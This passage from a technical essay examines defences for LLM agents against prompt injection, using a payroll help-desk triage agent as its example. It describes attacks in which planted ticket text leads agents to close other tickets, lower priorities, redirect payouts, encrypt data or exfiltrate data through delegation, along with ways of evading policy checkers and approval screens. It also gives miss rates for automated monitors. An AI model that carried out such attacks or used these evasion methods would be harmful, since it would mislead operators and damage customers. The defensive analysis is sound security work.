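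| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Any policy on the values; the tool's author must write any approval step |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and within the API key's permissions | Any policy on amounts, customers and other payment details |

LangChain lets developers attach code that runs when the agent calls a tool, but that code only monitors the call and can't reliably block it. This limitation matters most for Stripe's toolkit, because it handles payments. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may have its own checks.

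To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a simulated payment system. LangChain ran the call, and the account changed. The test covered only what the framework does with a bad call, so it did not require tricking a model.

Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a bug, and doing so would be unfair because LangChain cannot determine which accounts a merchant owns. But a developer who sees the framework reject malformed values could easily assume that it also rejects unauthorised ones.

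### ScopeGate's decision procedure

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and its tools. It goes through these steps in order and denies the call at the first failure:

1. **Tool listed.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Values allowed.** Each value that the policy restricts must be on its list of permitted values. The attacker's payout account fails here, because the list contains only the merchant's own account.
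3. **Amount within the ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Repeat-protection key present.** If the policy requires one, the call needs an idempotency key, a unique label that lets software recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The key must come from a trusted source, not from the model.
5. **Otherwise deny.** The call runs only if it passes every check that applies, and an error during checking counts as a failure.

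An early version of the third check let through the special value NaN ("not a number"). It denied amounts greater than the ceiling, but a computer treats any such comparison with NaN as false. The current rule requires the amount to be within the range, so it denies NaN.

Denying by default also avoids the ever-growing block list that Hardy warned about at Tymshare. If the company forgets to list a tool in ScopeGate, legitimate work that needs the tool stops, but an attacker gains nothing. This protection is weaker for values, because the second step checks only the values the policy restricts. If a developer restricts the payout account but forgets the refund destination, refunds can go anywhere.

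### Keeping model output out of the policy

ScopeGate's policy must not contain anything that came from a model. Suppose the payroll company let the triage agent read each new ticket and then list in the policy the tickets it might need to close. Text that could lead the agent to close ticket 4790 could also lead it to list 4790, and the check would approve the closure.

Mellafe Zuvic extends this rule to indirect routes, such as a list of verified accounts that a model helped fill in, and to policies that a model drafts before the system goes live. The policy also can't change during a conversation.

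Other designs are less strict. In Progent, one of the defences that Sharma and colleagues tested, a model writes a policy for each task and revises it as tool results arrive. Without these revisions, the share of unnecessary calls that Progent allowed, weighted by potential harm, rose from 10% to 16% with the stronger of two models. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that 5.6% of attacks on a banking agent still succeeded against Progent, compared with 46.5% when the agent had no defence. Most of the successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request couldn't specify who should receive the money.

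Banning all model-drafted rules seems stricter than necessary. If a model drafts rules from the company's own handbook, it hasn't read any attacker's text, so the main danger is a mistake, which a person can look for before the rules take effect. It is much riskier to have a model write rules after reading a ticket, which may contain an attacker's text.

### How far ScopeGate's results go

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it, which used tricks such as invisible characters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. In a second test, a model acting as the attacker was given the reason for each denial and tried again over 40 rounds. None of its 29 unauthorised attempts got through. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a separate test. All payments were simulated.

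The same person wrote ScopeGate and these tests, and the tests are small. If ScopeGate wrongly denied a quarter of legitimate calls, a test of ten would still have about a 6% chance of showing no wrongful denials. The 48 blocked attempts are roughly what you would expect from code that compares values exactly, since a misspelled account isn't on the list. Such a test is mostly useful for finding programming errors, and it did find the one involving NaN.

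The policy was also unusually easy to write because the merchant had only one correct payout account. The payroll company can't give its agent a short, permanent list of tickets it may close.

### Choosing from a fixed list of actions

A closed action vocabulary is a fixed list of permitted actions from which the model must choose. Koutidis and colleagues' October 2026 design for security operations combines such a list with the log filter described in the previous section. The model can propose blocking an internet address, stopping a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a prepared script. It names the action and a target, such as an address, but never writes the command.

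The central software first checks that the intent is on the list and that the target has the right form. It then inserts the target into a template for the machine's operating system and scans the finished command for forbidden programs and characters. Text planted in a log could still affect which action the model chooses and what it targets, but not how the command is written.

In a live exercise, 54 alerts led the model to propose 41 actions, 36 of which correctly blocked an attacker's address. The model failed in two ways:

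- **Wrong target.** It rightly chose to stop a process, but gave a value from another field of the alert instead of the process number. The validator would have rejected this value because it had the wrong form.
- **Wrong action.** The four proposals to block an address instead of disabling an account, mentioned in the previous section, would have passed every check.

Koutidis and colleagues say the closed vocabulary contained the second failure, but it did so only in the sense that the model couldn't do anything outside the list. Only the need for human approval stopped those four proposals.

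TrendAI recommends a similar restriction for databases, a proxy that permits only listed combinations of operation, table and column. A triage agent could then update the priority column of the ticket table but couldn't access the customer table. In the attack that encrypted customers' email addresses, the proxy would have blocked the first step, in which the agent enabled the database's encryption functions.

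TrendAI also suggests splitting the agent in two. One part reads tickets but can't change anything, while the other sets priorities but never receives the tickets' text. A typed hand-off between them passes only fixed fields, in this case a ticket number and a priority from 1 to 3. Those fields can't hold an instruction to encrypt the customer table, though they can still hold a wrong priority.

### Conditions on the state of a record

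Whether the agent should close a ticket depends on facts about that ticket, which a list of permitted values can't express. A state precondition is a fact that must be true in the company's records before a call may run. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* notes that rewording can't bypass such conditions, because they query the system's actual state instead of free text.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a checker around this idea. It reads the current records from the trusted system before each decision, so a planted note claiming that the customer has agreed to something doesn't count as evidence. A policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions, and a call runs only if

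(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no error occurs).

Rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, an agent may have to look up an order before changing it, or may be allowed to change it only once. The checker records each approved call before running it, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation just because the first response got lost.

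The researchers proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, that the checker applies its rules exactly as written. The proof can't show that the rules are right, and the protection depends on every important call going through the checker.

In simulated customer service, five small models made at least 33 changes that violated the policy when run without the checker, and none with it. They completed 70.9% of tasks with the checker when its denials included explanations, and 72.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

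### A policy for the payroll company's help desk

The company could combine permitted values and state preconditions in a policy like this:

| Operation | Permitted values | Required state | Result if unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the first priority | 1 to 4 | The ticket is open and has no priority | Deny |
| Raise a priority | Any more urgent level | The ticket is open | Deny |
| Lower a priority | Any less urgent level | The ticket is open, and an employee has approved the lower level | Keep the current priority and ask staff |
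| Close as a duplicate | The number of another ticket | Both tickets are open, and an employee has confirmed the link between them | Leave the ticket open and ask staff |
| Close as resolved | "Resolved" | The ticket is open, and its owner has confirmed the repair | Leave the ticket open |
| Edit a routing rule | A queue on the list of active queues | A manager has approved this exact change | Deny and alert the manager |
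| Anything else | None | None | Deny |

A check can allow a call, deny it, or refer it to staff. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which sets out formal requirements for such checks, calls the third result "escalate". The paper also requires that the same inputs always produce the same decision, which rules out using a model to decide.

Ticket 4815 can still lead the agent to propose closing ticket 4790 as a duplicate. The operation is on the list and both ticket numbers exist, but no employee has confirmed the link, so 4790 stays open however convincing the text in 4815 is. The agent also can't send complaints about bank details to the abandoned queue, because that queue isn't on the active list and no manager has approved the change.

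This works only if the agent can't create the facts that the policy checks. If it could confirm links itself, planted text could make it confirm one and then close the ticket. So the company should let only employees confirm links and record a customer's confirmation through something like a button in the customer's account, not a model's reading of an email. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly.

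The policy also delays legitimate work. Ticket 4803 was a duplicate, but the agent must now wait for an employee to confirm the link before closing it. The company could drop that requirement when both tickets come from the same customer, though it would then rely on the agent to judge whether the tickets describe the same fault.

### When a permitted value is the wrong one

Suppose ticket 4790, about unpaid salaries, has just arrived, and text in an older ticket leads the agent to set its priority to 4. The policy allows the call because the tool is on the list, the ticket is open and has no priority yet, and 4 is a permitted value. As a result, nobody gets paged about the ticket.

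A value check can confirm that 4 is a valid priority, but not that it is the right one for this ticket. The policy can't exclude 4, because many tickets deserve it. It could require priority 1 for every report of unpaid salaries, but the software would first have to recognise such a report, which is the judgement the company uses the model for. A fixed rule could look for words such as "salary" and "unpaid", but it would miss some urgent tickets and catch some trivial ones.

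Yu and colleagues measured a version of this problem in banking. Their rules allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before, and no money reached the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked trials, the attack prompted the agent to pay someone the user had paid before. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 trials and involved $41,250 of simulated money.

In those trials, the attacker didn't get the money. But an attacker targeting the help desk may need only permitted values, because setting the priority to 4 is enough to delay ticket 4790 for three days. The company needs other measures, such as human approval or a way to reverse changes, for choices that the policy permits.

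Checking tool calls also can't stop harm that the agent does through what it writes. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks that worked through the agent's reply succeeded in 41.0% of cases without the checker and 30.2% with it. The help-desk policy would likewise let through a falsely reassuring summary of an urgent ticket.

### The cost of writing and maintaining the rules

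Even a modest policy takes some work. For three kinds of customer service, Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules covering 43 tools. A model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them.

Yu and colleagues automated more of the process and recorded what went wrong. One written policy required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools needed to authenticate them, so every tool would have stayed blocked. In a test without automatic checks for such defects, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

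Other mistakes appear only when the rule is tested on real work. A telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model reversed this and produced a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but when the researchers replayed successful recorded conversations, they found that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Before enforcing a new policy, the payroll company could likewise run last month's tool calls through it to see which ones it would have refused.

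Correctly functioning rules can also block legitimate work. These results compare the share of legitimate tasks completed with and without a policy, when no attack was under way:

| Policy and type of work | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
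| Yu and colleagues, Slack messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Sankar and colleagues, read-only policy in seven fields | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Yu and colleagues' policies mostly required the user to have named whatever the agent was about to change or contact. This prevents the agent from completing many Slack tasks, because it has to find the right person or link by reading messages. The triage agent would have the same problem, since it learns almost everything from tickets. Sankar and colleagues' read-only policy blocked every task that needed a change, but it blocked no legitimate tasks in telecoms, because none of them needed one.

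A stricter policy doesn't always block more legitimate work. Sharma and colleagues found that Progent and another defence, AC4A, left similar amounts of unnecessary access open with the stronger model. AC4A reduced the task completion rate by 35 percentage points, while Progent didn't reduce it. These results suggest that how well a policy fits the work matters more than how strict it is, though they may not apply to handwritten rules because a model writes the policies in both systems.

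Explaining each denial to the agent also helps. When Sankar and colleagues' checker included the broken rule in each denial, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents more often met the missing requirement and retried successfully.

The rules also need upkeep, especially when two systems enforce them. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a policy check refused none of 54 legitimate tasks, but 6 failed because a second control permitted changes in fewer folders than the policy did. A reorganisation at the payroll company could easily cause a similar mismatch. If somebody adds a new queue to the ticketing system but not to the policy, the agent's legitimate edits involving that queue will fail. Permitting every queue would be a quick fix, but it would also let the agent reach the abandoned queue again if a manager approved a change without checking where it led.

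## Tying an action to the people whose requests and text caused it

The payroll company's policy requires an employee to confirm every duplicate because it doesn't take into account whose requests and text led to the call. If the software tracked this, it could stop the agent when one customer's text led it to try to close another customer's ticket. It could still let the agent close ticket 4803 without confirmation, because the same customer wrote both that ticket and the one it duplicates.

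### Three choices of permissions

Suppose an administrator asks the triage agent to process ticket 4815, which a customer wrote. The ticket's text leads the agent to propose closing ticket 4790, which belongs to someone else. Whether the API call to close ticket 4790 should run depends on whose permissions it carries.

The simplest choice is to check the action against the service account's permissions. That account may close any ticket, so ticket 4790 closes. Surapani and colleagues find this arrangement in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where each agent acts under a service role and its calls contain nothing about the person it is working for. They say Google's and Microsoft's agent platforms work the same way.

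The company could instead limit the call to what the person who started the task may do. This would prevent workflow identity hijacking, because a stranger who emails the support address has no right to read the finance director's mailbox. But it wouldn't protect ticket 4790, because an administrator's permissions cover far more than the current task. The administrator only wanted ticket 4815 processed, but may close any ticket. The ServiceNow agents failed in the same way when they followed a low-privileged user's text with an administrator's permissions.

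The strictest choice is to allow only what every person who influenced the call may do. If *W* is the set of those people and *P*(*x*) is the set of changes that person *x* may make, the call may run only if it belongs to

⋂ *P*(*x*), taken over every *x* in *W*.

Here *W* contains the administrator and the customer. The customer has no right to close 4790, so the software refuses.

| Permissions used | Set the priority of 4815 | Close 4790 | Edit a routing rule |
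|---|---|---|---|
| Service account's | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Administrator's | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only those the administrator and customer share | Allowed if customers may influence their own ticket's priority | Refused | Refused |

The strictest choice is also the hardest to put into practice, because the company has to decide what customers may cause, not just what they may do themselves. For example, customers can't set a ticket's priority in the ticketing system, but their descriptions must be able to affect it for the help desk to be useful.

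The software also needs to know who influenced the call, but Siu and colleagues point out that it can't observe this directly. The cautious alternative is to count everyone whose text the model has read as an influence. But once the triage agent has read ten customers' tickets while looking for duplicates, the permissions they share shrink to almost nothing. None of the ten may change another's ticket, so the agent couldn't even close ticket 4803. To make the strictest choice workable, the company has to control which text reaches which decision.

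### Passing on less authority at each step

The problem gets worse when agents give work to other agents. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox:

1. The agent reads a message containing planted text that asks for a payment.
2. It passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the fact that the user only authorised reading.
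3. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential.
4. The payment service recognises the caller and makes the payment. It can't tell that the request came from an email.

The user may well have the right to make payments but didn't delegate it for this task, so checking the user's permissions wouldn't help. Surapani and colleagues therefore require authority to shrink or stay the same with each delegation. An agent that may only read invoices can pass on only that permission, so the finance agent's payment fails.

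They also propose that an agent that has read untrusted text should need fresh authorisation before it changes anything in the same session. That suits an assistant that summarises invoices, but the triage agent starts every run by reading a stranger's ticket, so it would need fresh authorisation every time.

Muruaga notes that existing standards for login tokens can record that a user delegated to one agent and that agent to another, but recording the chain doesn't reduce what the last agent may do. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ran the agent framework LangGraph and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of the three narrows delegated authority by default.

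Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that issues a narrower token at each step. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The size of that gap mostly reflects how many actions they put into the simulation. The more useful finding is that, with the broker, the number of actions a sub-agent could reach depended on its task and not on the size of the company's systems. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

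### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, tested a more detailed version of shrinking authority. When a user starts a task, trusted software issues a grant. The grant names its holder and purpose, the kinds of data it covers (*L*), the permitted operations (*O*), the destinations to which data may go (*S*), and how many further delegations it allows (*d*). A parent agent can give a child agent a new grant only if the purpose is the same or narrower and

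*L*(child) ⊆ *L*(parent), *O*(child) ⊆ *O*(parent), *S*(child) ⊆ *S*(parent), *d*(child) < *d*(parent).

Ordinary code outside the model checks every action against the grant. If the user cancels the task, all grants derived from it stop working, so a sub-agent that starts its job late can't act.

The researchers tested DelegateGuard on five kinds of office work, such as summarising a confidential contract. They planted instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. The instructions were meant to make an agent send data outside, widen a grant or act after cancellation, which gave 45 combinations. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate counterparts. The researchers acknowledge that this mainly shows that the code enforces its rules, because every attack broke one of them.

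In a harder test, agents could exchange messages and try again after a refusal. With DelegateGuard, data leaked in 9 of 45 attacked runs, compared with 38 without it, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate runs. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read, and the planted text got it to include the secret.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no checker that ignores content can prevent such leaks. If it permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one that contains a secret but has the same author, purpose, labels and destination. For the same reason, the payroll company's value checks can't distinguish a deserved priority of 4 from a false one.

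In a related test, data leaked in 20% of attacked runs with either DelegateGuard or a plain list of permitted destinations. But the list allowed ten other unauthorised actions that DelegateGuard stopped. Five came after the user had cancelled the task, and five sent the wrong data through a permitted tool.

Each check takes one or two microseconds, so the main burden is writing good grants. When the original grant included one unnecessary outside destination, 30 of the 45 attacks got through.

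### Bounded Agents

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* also narrows authority at each delegation, and it takes account of earlier events in the session. An agent might be allowed to read confidential documents and to send external email, but not to do both in one session. When one agent delegates to another, it cannot add to the permitted resources, actions or kinds of data, or remove any forbidden combinations.

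Before an action runs, software outside the model makes six checks:

- The agent's identity is genuine.
- The action is within its scope and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
- The authorisation belongs to this task.
- Somebody has approved the action if its impact is high.
- The audit log is available to record it.
- The action fits the purpose declared at the start.

In Muruaga's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, the software inserted the attacker's call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, instead of waiting for a model to fall for an attack. This simulates an attacker who fully controls the model. The AgentDojo figures count attacks that took effect in the simulation, while those from a second benchmark, InjecAgent, show only whether the checks would have let the call through.

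| Benchmark and type of attack | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the task | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The last row matters most for a help desk. Stealing data usually takes two steps, reading it and sending it out, so a rule against combining them works well. The direct-harm attacks that survived needed only one permitted action, as closing ticket 4790 does. In AgentDojo, 14 of the 18 attacks that survived used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event. Muruaga leaves such cases to checks on the values in each call.

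The rules must also be complete. Removing one forbidden pair raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks in InjecAgent from 0% to 39.9%. The record of past actions covers only one session, so an attacker can read data in one session and send it in another. That would be a serious gap at the payroll company, where every ticket starts a new run.

The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle laptop. But they reduced the share of tasks agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions.

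### CaMeL

Permission grants limit what an agent may do, but they don't show whose text led it to act. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, track text from its source to the tool call.

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL on an earlier idea of Willison's, which is to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. Suppose an administrator asks CaMeL to summarise ticket 4815 and email the summary to the account manager named in it. A simplified version of the program it writes might look like this:

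```python
ticket  = get_ticket(4815)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this ticket", ticket)
address = ask_reader("Find the account manager's address", ticket)
send_email(address, summary)
```

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how the parts fit together:

1. A planning model reads the administrator's request, but not the ticket, and writes the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
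3. When the program needs something from the ticket, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores each value with tags, which can record where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against policies written as ordinary code.

The planted text in ticket 4815 can't add a line to the program that closes ticket 4790, because the program was written before any model read ticket 4815. The text can still make the reading model return an attacker's address. Splitting the models would not prevent this on its own, but the tags would show that the address came from a customer's text, and a policy could then stop the email.

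On AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

### FIDES

CaMeL plans the whole task in advance, which is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time:

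1. Software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and records who may read it.
2. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software hides it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have an isolated model extract something from it.
4. It can also open the variable, but from then on the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted.
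5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. It can refuse any important action that the planning model chose in an untrusted conversation.

Instead of only marking data as trusted or untrusted, the labels can list everyone who might have written it. Text that combines two sources is labelled with the writers of both. This list is the set *W* that the strictest choice of permissions requires. The tests used only the trusted and untrusted labels.

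Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, but none succeeded against that agent or FIDES when policies were on. Costa and colleagues reached this result after reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand and excluding several kinds of attack, including those that changed a text without affecting the agent's steps or leaking anything. An attack that produced a falsely reassuring ticket summary might well be excluded for that reason.

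This table gives the share of tasks completed with no attack under way:

| Type of work | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. Average completion across the four types of work falls from about 84% for an agent without protection to 50% with FIDES. Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Newer models would probably do better.

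No model can recover the rest of the loss, because FIDES blocks some tasks on purpose. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which an agent can't do while also keeping the file from affecting its actions.

### What later work found

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tags. For example, a program might start by assuming a customer is rich, correct this if the balance is low, and send an email if the assumption still holds. When the balance is high, the correction never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the assumption as depending on a secret. The email is then sent, which reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't easily exploit this, because the planning model writes the program without reading the attacker's text, but the gap means that CaMeL's tracking isn't a full guarantee.

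Garby and colleagues also found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own system completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without the checks. Attacks on their system succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The system has a computer-checked proof that its tracking works, but the proof covers only how labels spread, so a company could still write a bad policy.

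Other tests confirm that CaMeL stops most attacks but greatly increases token use. In *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, 20 of 13,935 attacks got past CaMeL. CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. The paper's own system let no attacks through and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with only 17,100 tokens per run, so much of CaMeL's token use may be avoidable.

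FIDES can cost far more than CaMeL when each task has many steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both systems to 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. The model fees came to $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES.

CaMeL also needs more preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that developers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any results. This is a small job that a company has to do only once for each set of tools.

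A help desk poses a more basic difficulty. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that systems of this kind trust the user who gives the task, but when a ticket starts the run, the only person giving the agent a task is a stranger. The payroll company would have to treat its own standing instructions as the trusted request and the whole ticket as untrusted data.

### Separate reading and writing agents

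A company can get much of this protection more simply by splitting the agent in two, as TrendAI suggests. The reading agent passes the writing agent only a typed hand-off with two fields:

```json
{ "ticket_id": 4815, "priority": 3 }
```

Even if a planted ticket misled the reading agent, the attacker's instructions would never reach the writing agent, so it couldn't encrypt customers' email addresses as TrendAI's single agent did. The writing agent processes only two fields, so a few lines of ordinary code could set the priority instead of a language model.

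The protection comes more from the narrow hand-off than from having two agents. ServiceNow's agents also had separate jobs, but one could describe a task to another in words, and that description couldrry the planted instruction. Adding a free-text field such as "reason" to the payroll company's hand-off would let planted instructions pass in the same way if a model read that field. The program should also fill in the ticket number itself, because otherwise text in ticket 4815 could make the reading agent return the number 4790.

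A false but valid priority still gets through. Costa and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for FIDES, in which the isolated model may return only a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list. They didn't test this feature. They argue that a yes or no is fairly safe because it gives untrusted text only one bit of influence. A choice among four priorities gives it log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is too little to describe an attack on a database but enough to delay the repair of unpaid salaries by three days.

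The company can at least limit who can choose those two bits. It could start one isolated reading agent that is given only ticket 4790 and returns its priority, and another that compares tickets to find duplicates. Only the author of 4790 could then influence its priority, so text in an older ticket could no longer lower it. Someone whose employees haven't been paid has no reason to play the problem down. Customers could still exaggerate, which would wake an engineer but wouldn't hide an emergency.

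The same separation does much less for security alerts, because the attacker often writes part of the evidence in their own case.

### When the outsider's text is the job

All these designs keep outsiders' text from choosing the operation, but a help desk needs that text to determine some of the values in the call. Costa and colleagues mention a stricter policy that requires the values in a call to be trusted too, but the triage agent could then never set a priority based on a customer's description. A company whose automation acts on what outsiders write therefore has to decide which results their text may affect.

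Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, offers a quick way to find the dangerous cases. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs to read untrusted text, see private data and change systems should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The triage agent does all three, since it reads strangers' tickets, can see other customers' tickets and changes records.

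Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and changes state can do harm even if it never sees private data. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk", and a Meta employee explained that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters. By that definition, the payroll company can't satisfy the rule by hiding private data from the agent, because the ticket queue is a sensitive system.

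The rule can also miss problems that appear only across several agents or sessions. A reading agent and a writing agent may each have just two of the properties, while planted text passes freely between them. Saved notes can also carry planted text from one session to the next. The company should therefore count the properties of the whole workflow.

Strict separation isn't always the best trade-off between blocking attacks and completing tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on newly written attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time without any defence. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. The percentages appear to be based on 40 cases. If so, the two defences differed by only two successful attacks.

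For a reversible change, such as a change of priority, a company might reasonably prefer a defence that lets a few more attacks through but allows most of the work to get done. Routing rules, however, should change in response to the company's own reorganisations, so the payroll company loses almost nothing by preventing any customer's text from influencing edits to them.

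## Human approval, limits on volume and reversal

Even a good fixed policy can permit a harmful change, such as giving ticket 4790 a priority of 4. The company can ask a person to approve changes before they take effect, limit how many changes the agent makes, or undo the wrong ones afterwards. Approval only helps if the person has the right information and reads it.

### What the reviewer needs to see

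An approval screen should show the call the software will run, not the agent's description of it, because text that misled the agent can also shape that description. In the experiment that encrypted customers' email addresses, the agent reported only that it had set a ticket's priority. TrendAI recommends showing the raw call, the table it targets and the number of rows it affects. An operator who saw a command to encrypt data across the whole customer table would probably reject it.

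Seeing the raw call isn't always enough for a person to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

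The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those values, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
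| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance, so the extra information seems to have mattered more than how it was arranged. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

For ticket 4790, an employee would learn very little from a prompt that reads "close_ticket, 4790, duplicate". The screen should show the original text of both tickets, the customers who wrote them, the current priority, and that ticket 4815 started the run. The employee could then see that a run started by a stranger's ticket was about to close a report of unpaid salaries. However, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line.

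### Supervised mode in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's supervised mode lets a user review each action before a tool carries it out. AppOmni recommends this mode for tools that send email or that create, read, change or delete records. In Costello's test, however, the administrator had asked for the attacker's ticket to be processed, so an edit to that ticket might have seemed like part of the task unless the screen showed where the new text came from.

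Customers also need to check a system-wide setting that can override supervised mode. When it is on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those marked as supervised. ServiceNow leaves it off by default.

Supervised mode works best when a person starts the run, because that person is there to answer approval requests. At the payroll company, a ticket can start the agent at three in the morning, so its approval request would have to wait in a queue. Ticket 4790 should keep its priority and deadline during the wait, which would otherwise delay the repair.

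### How often people approve without checking

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so real employees may be more careful, but even if employees rejected three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

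Anthropic's automated check, a model that judges each call, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published this result while making the check the default, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. TrendAI insists that the reviewer be a person, because planted text could mislead a second model too. Anthropic reduces that risk by hiding tool results and the agent's explanations from the checking model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier evaluation, the check still missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

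Anthropic's design also depends on comparing each call with a user's request. The payroll company's agent has no such request, only a standing instruction to triage tickets, and closing a supposed duplicate fits that instruction. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

At 33 seconds per prompt, reviewing 200 closures a day would also take an employee almost two hours, and by the end the employee might be approving nearly everything. In a small survey in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

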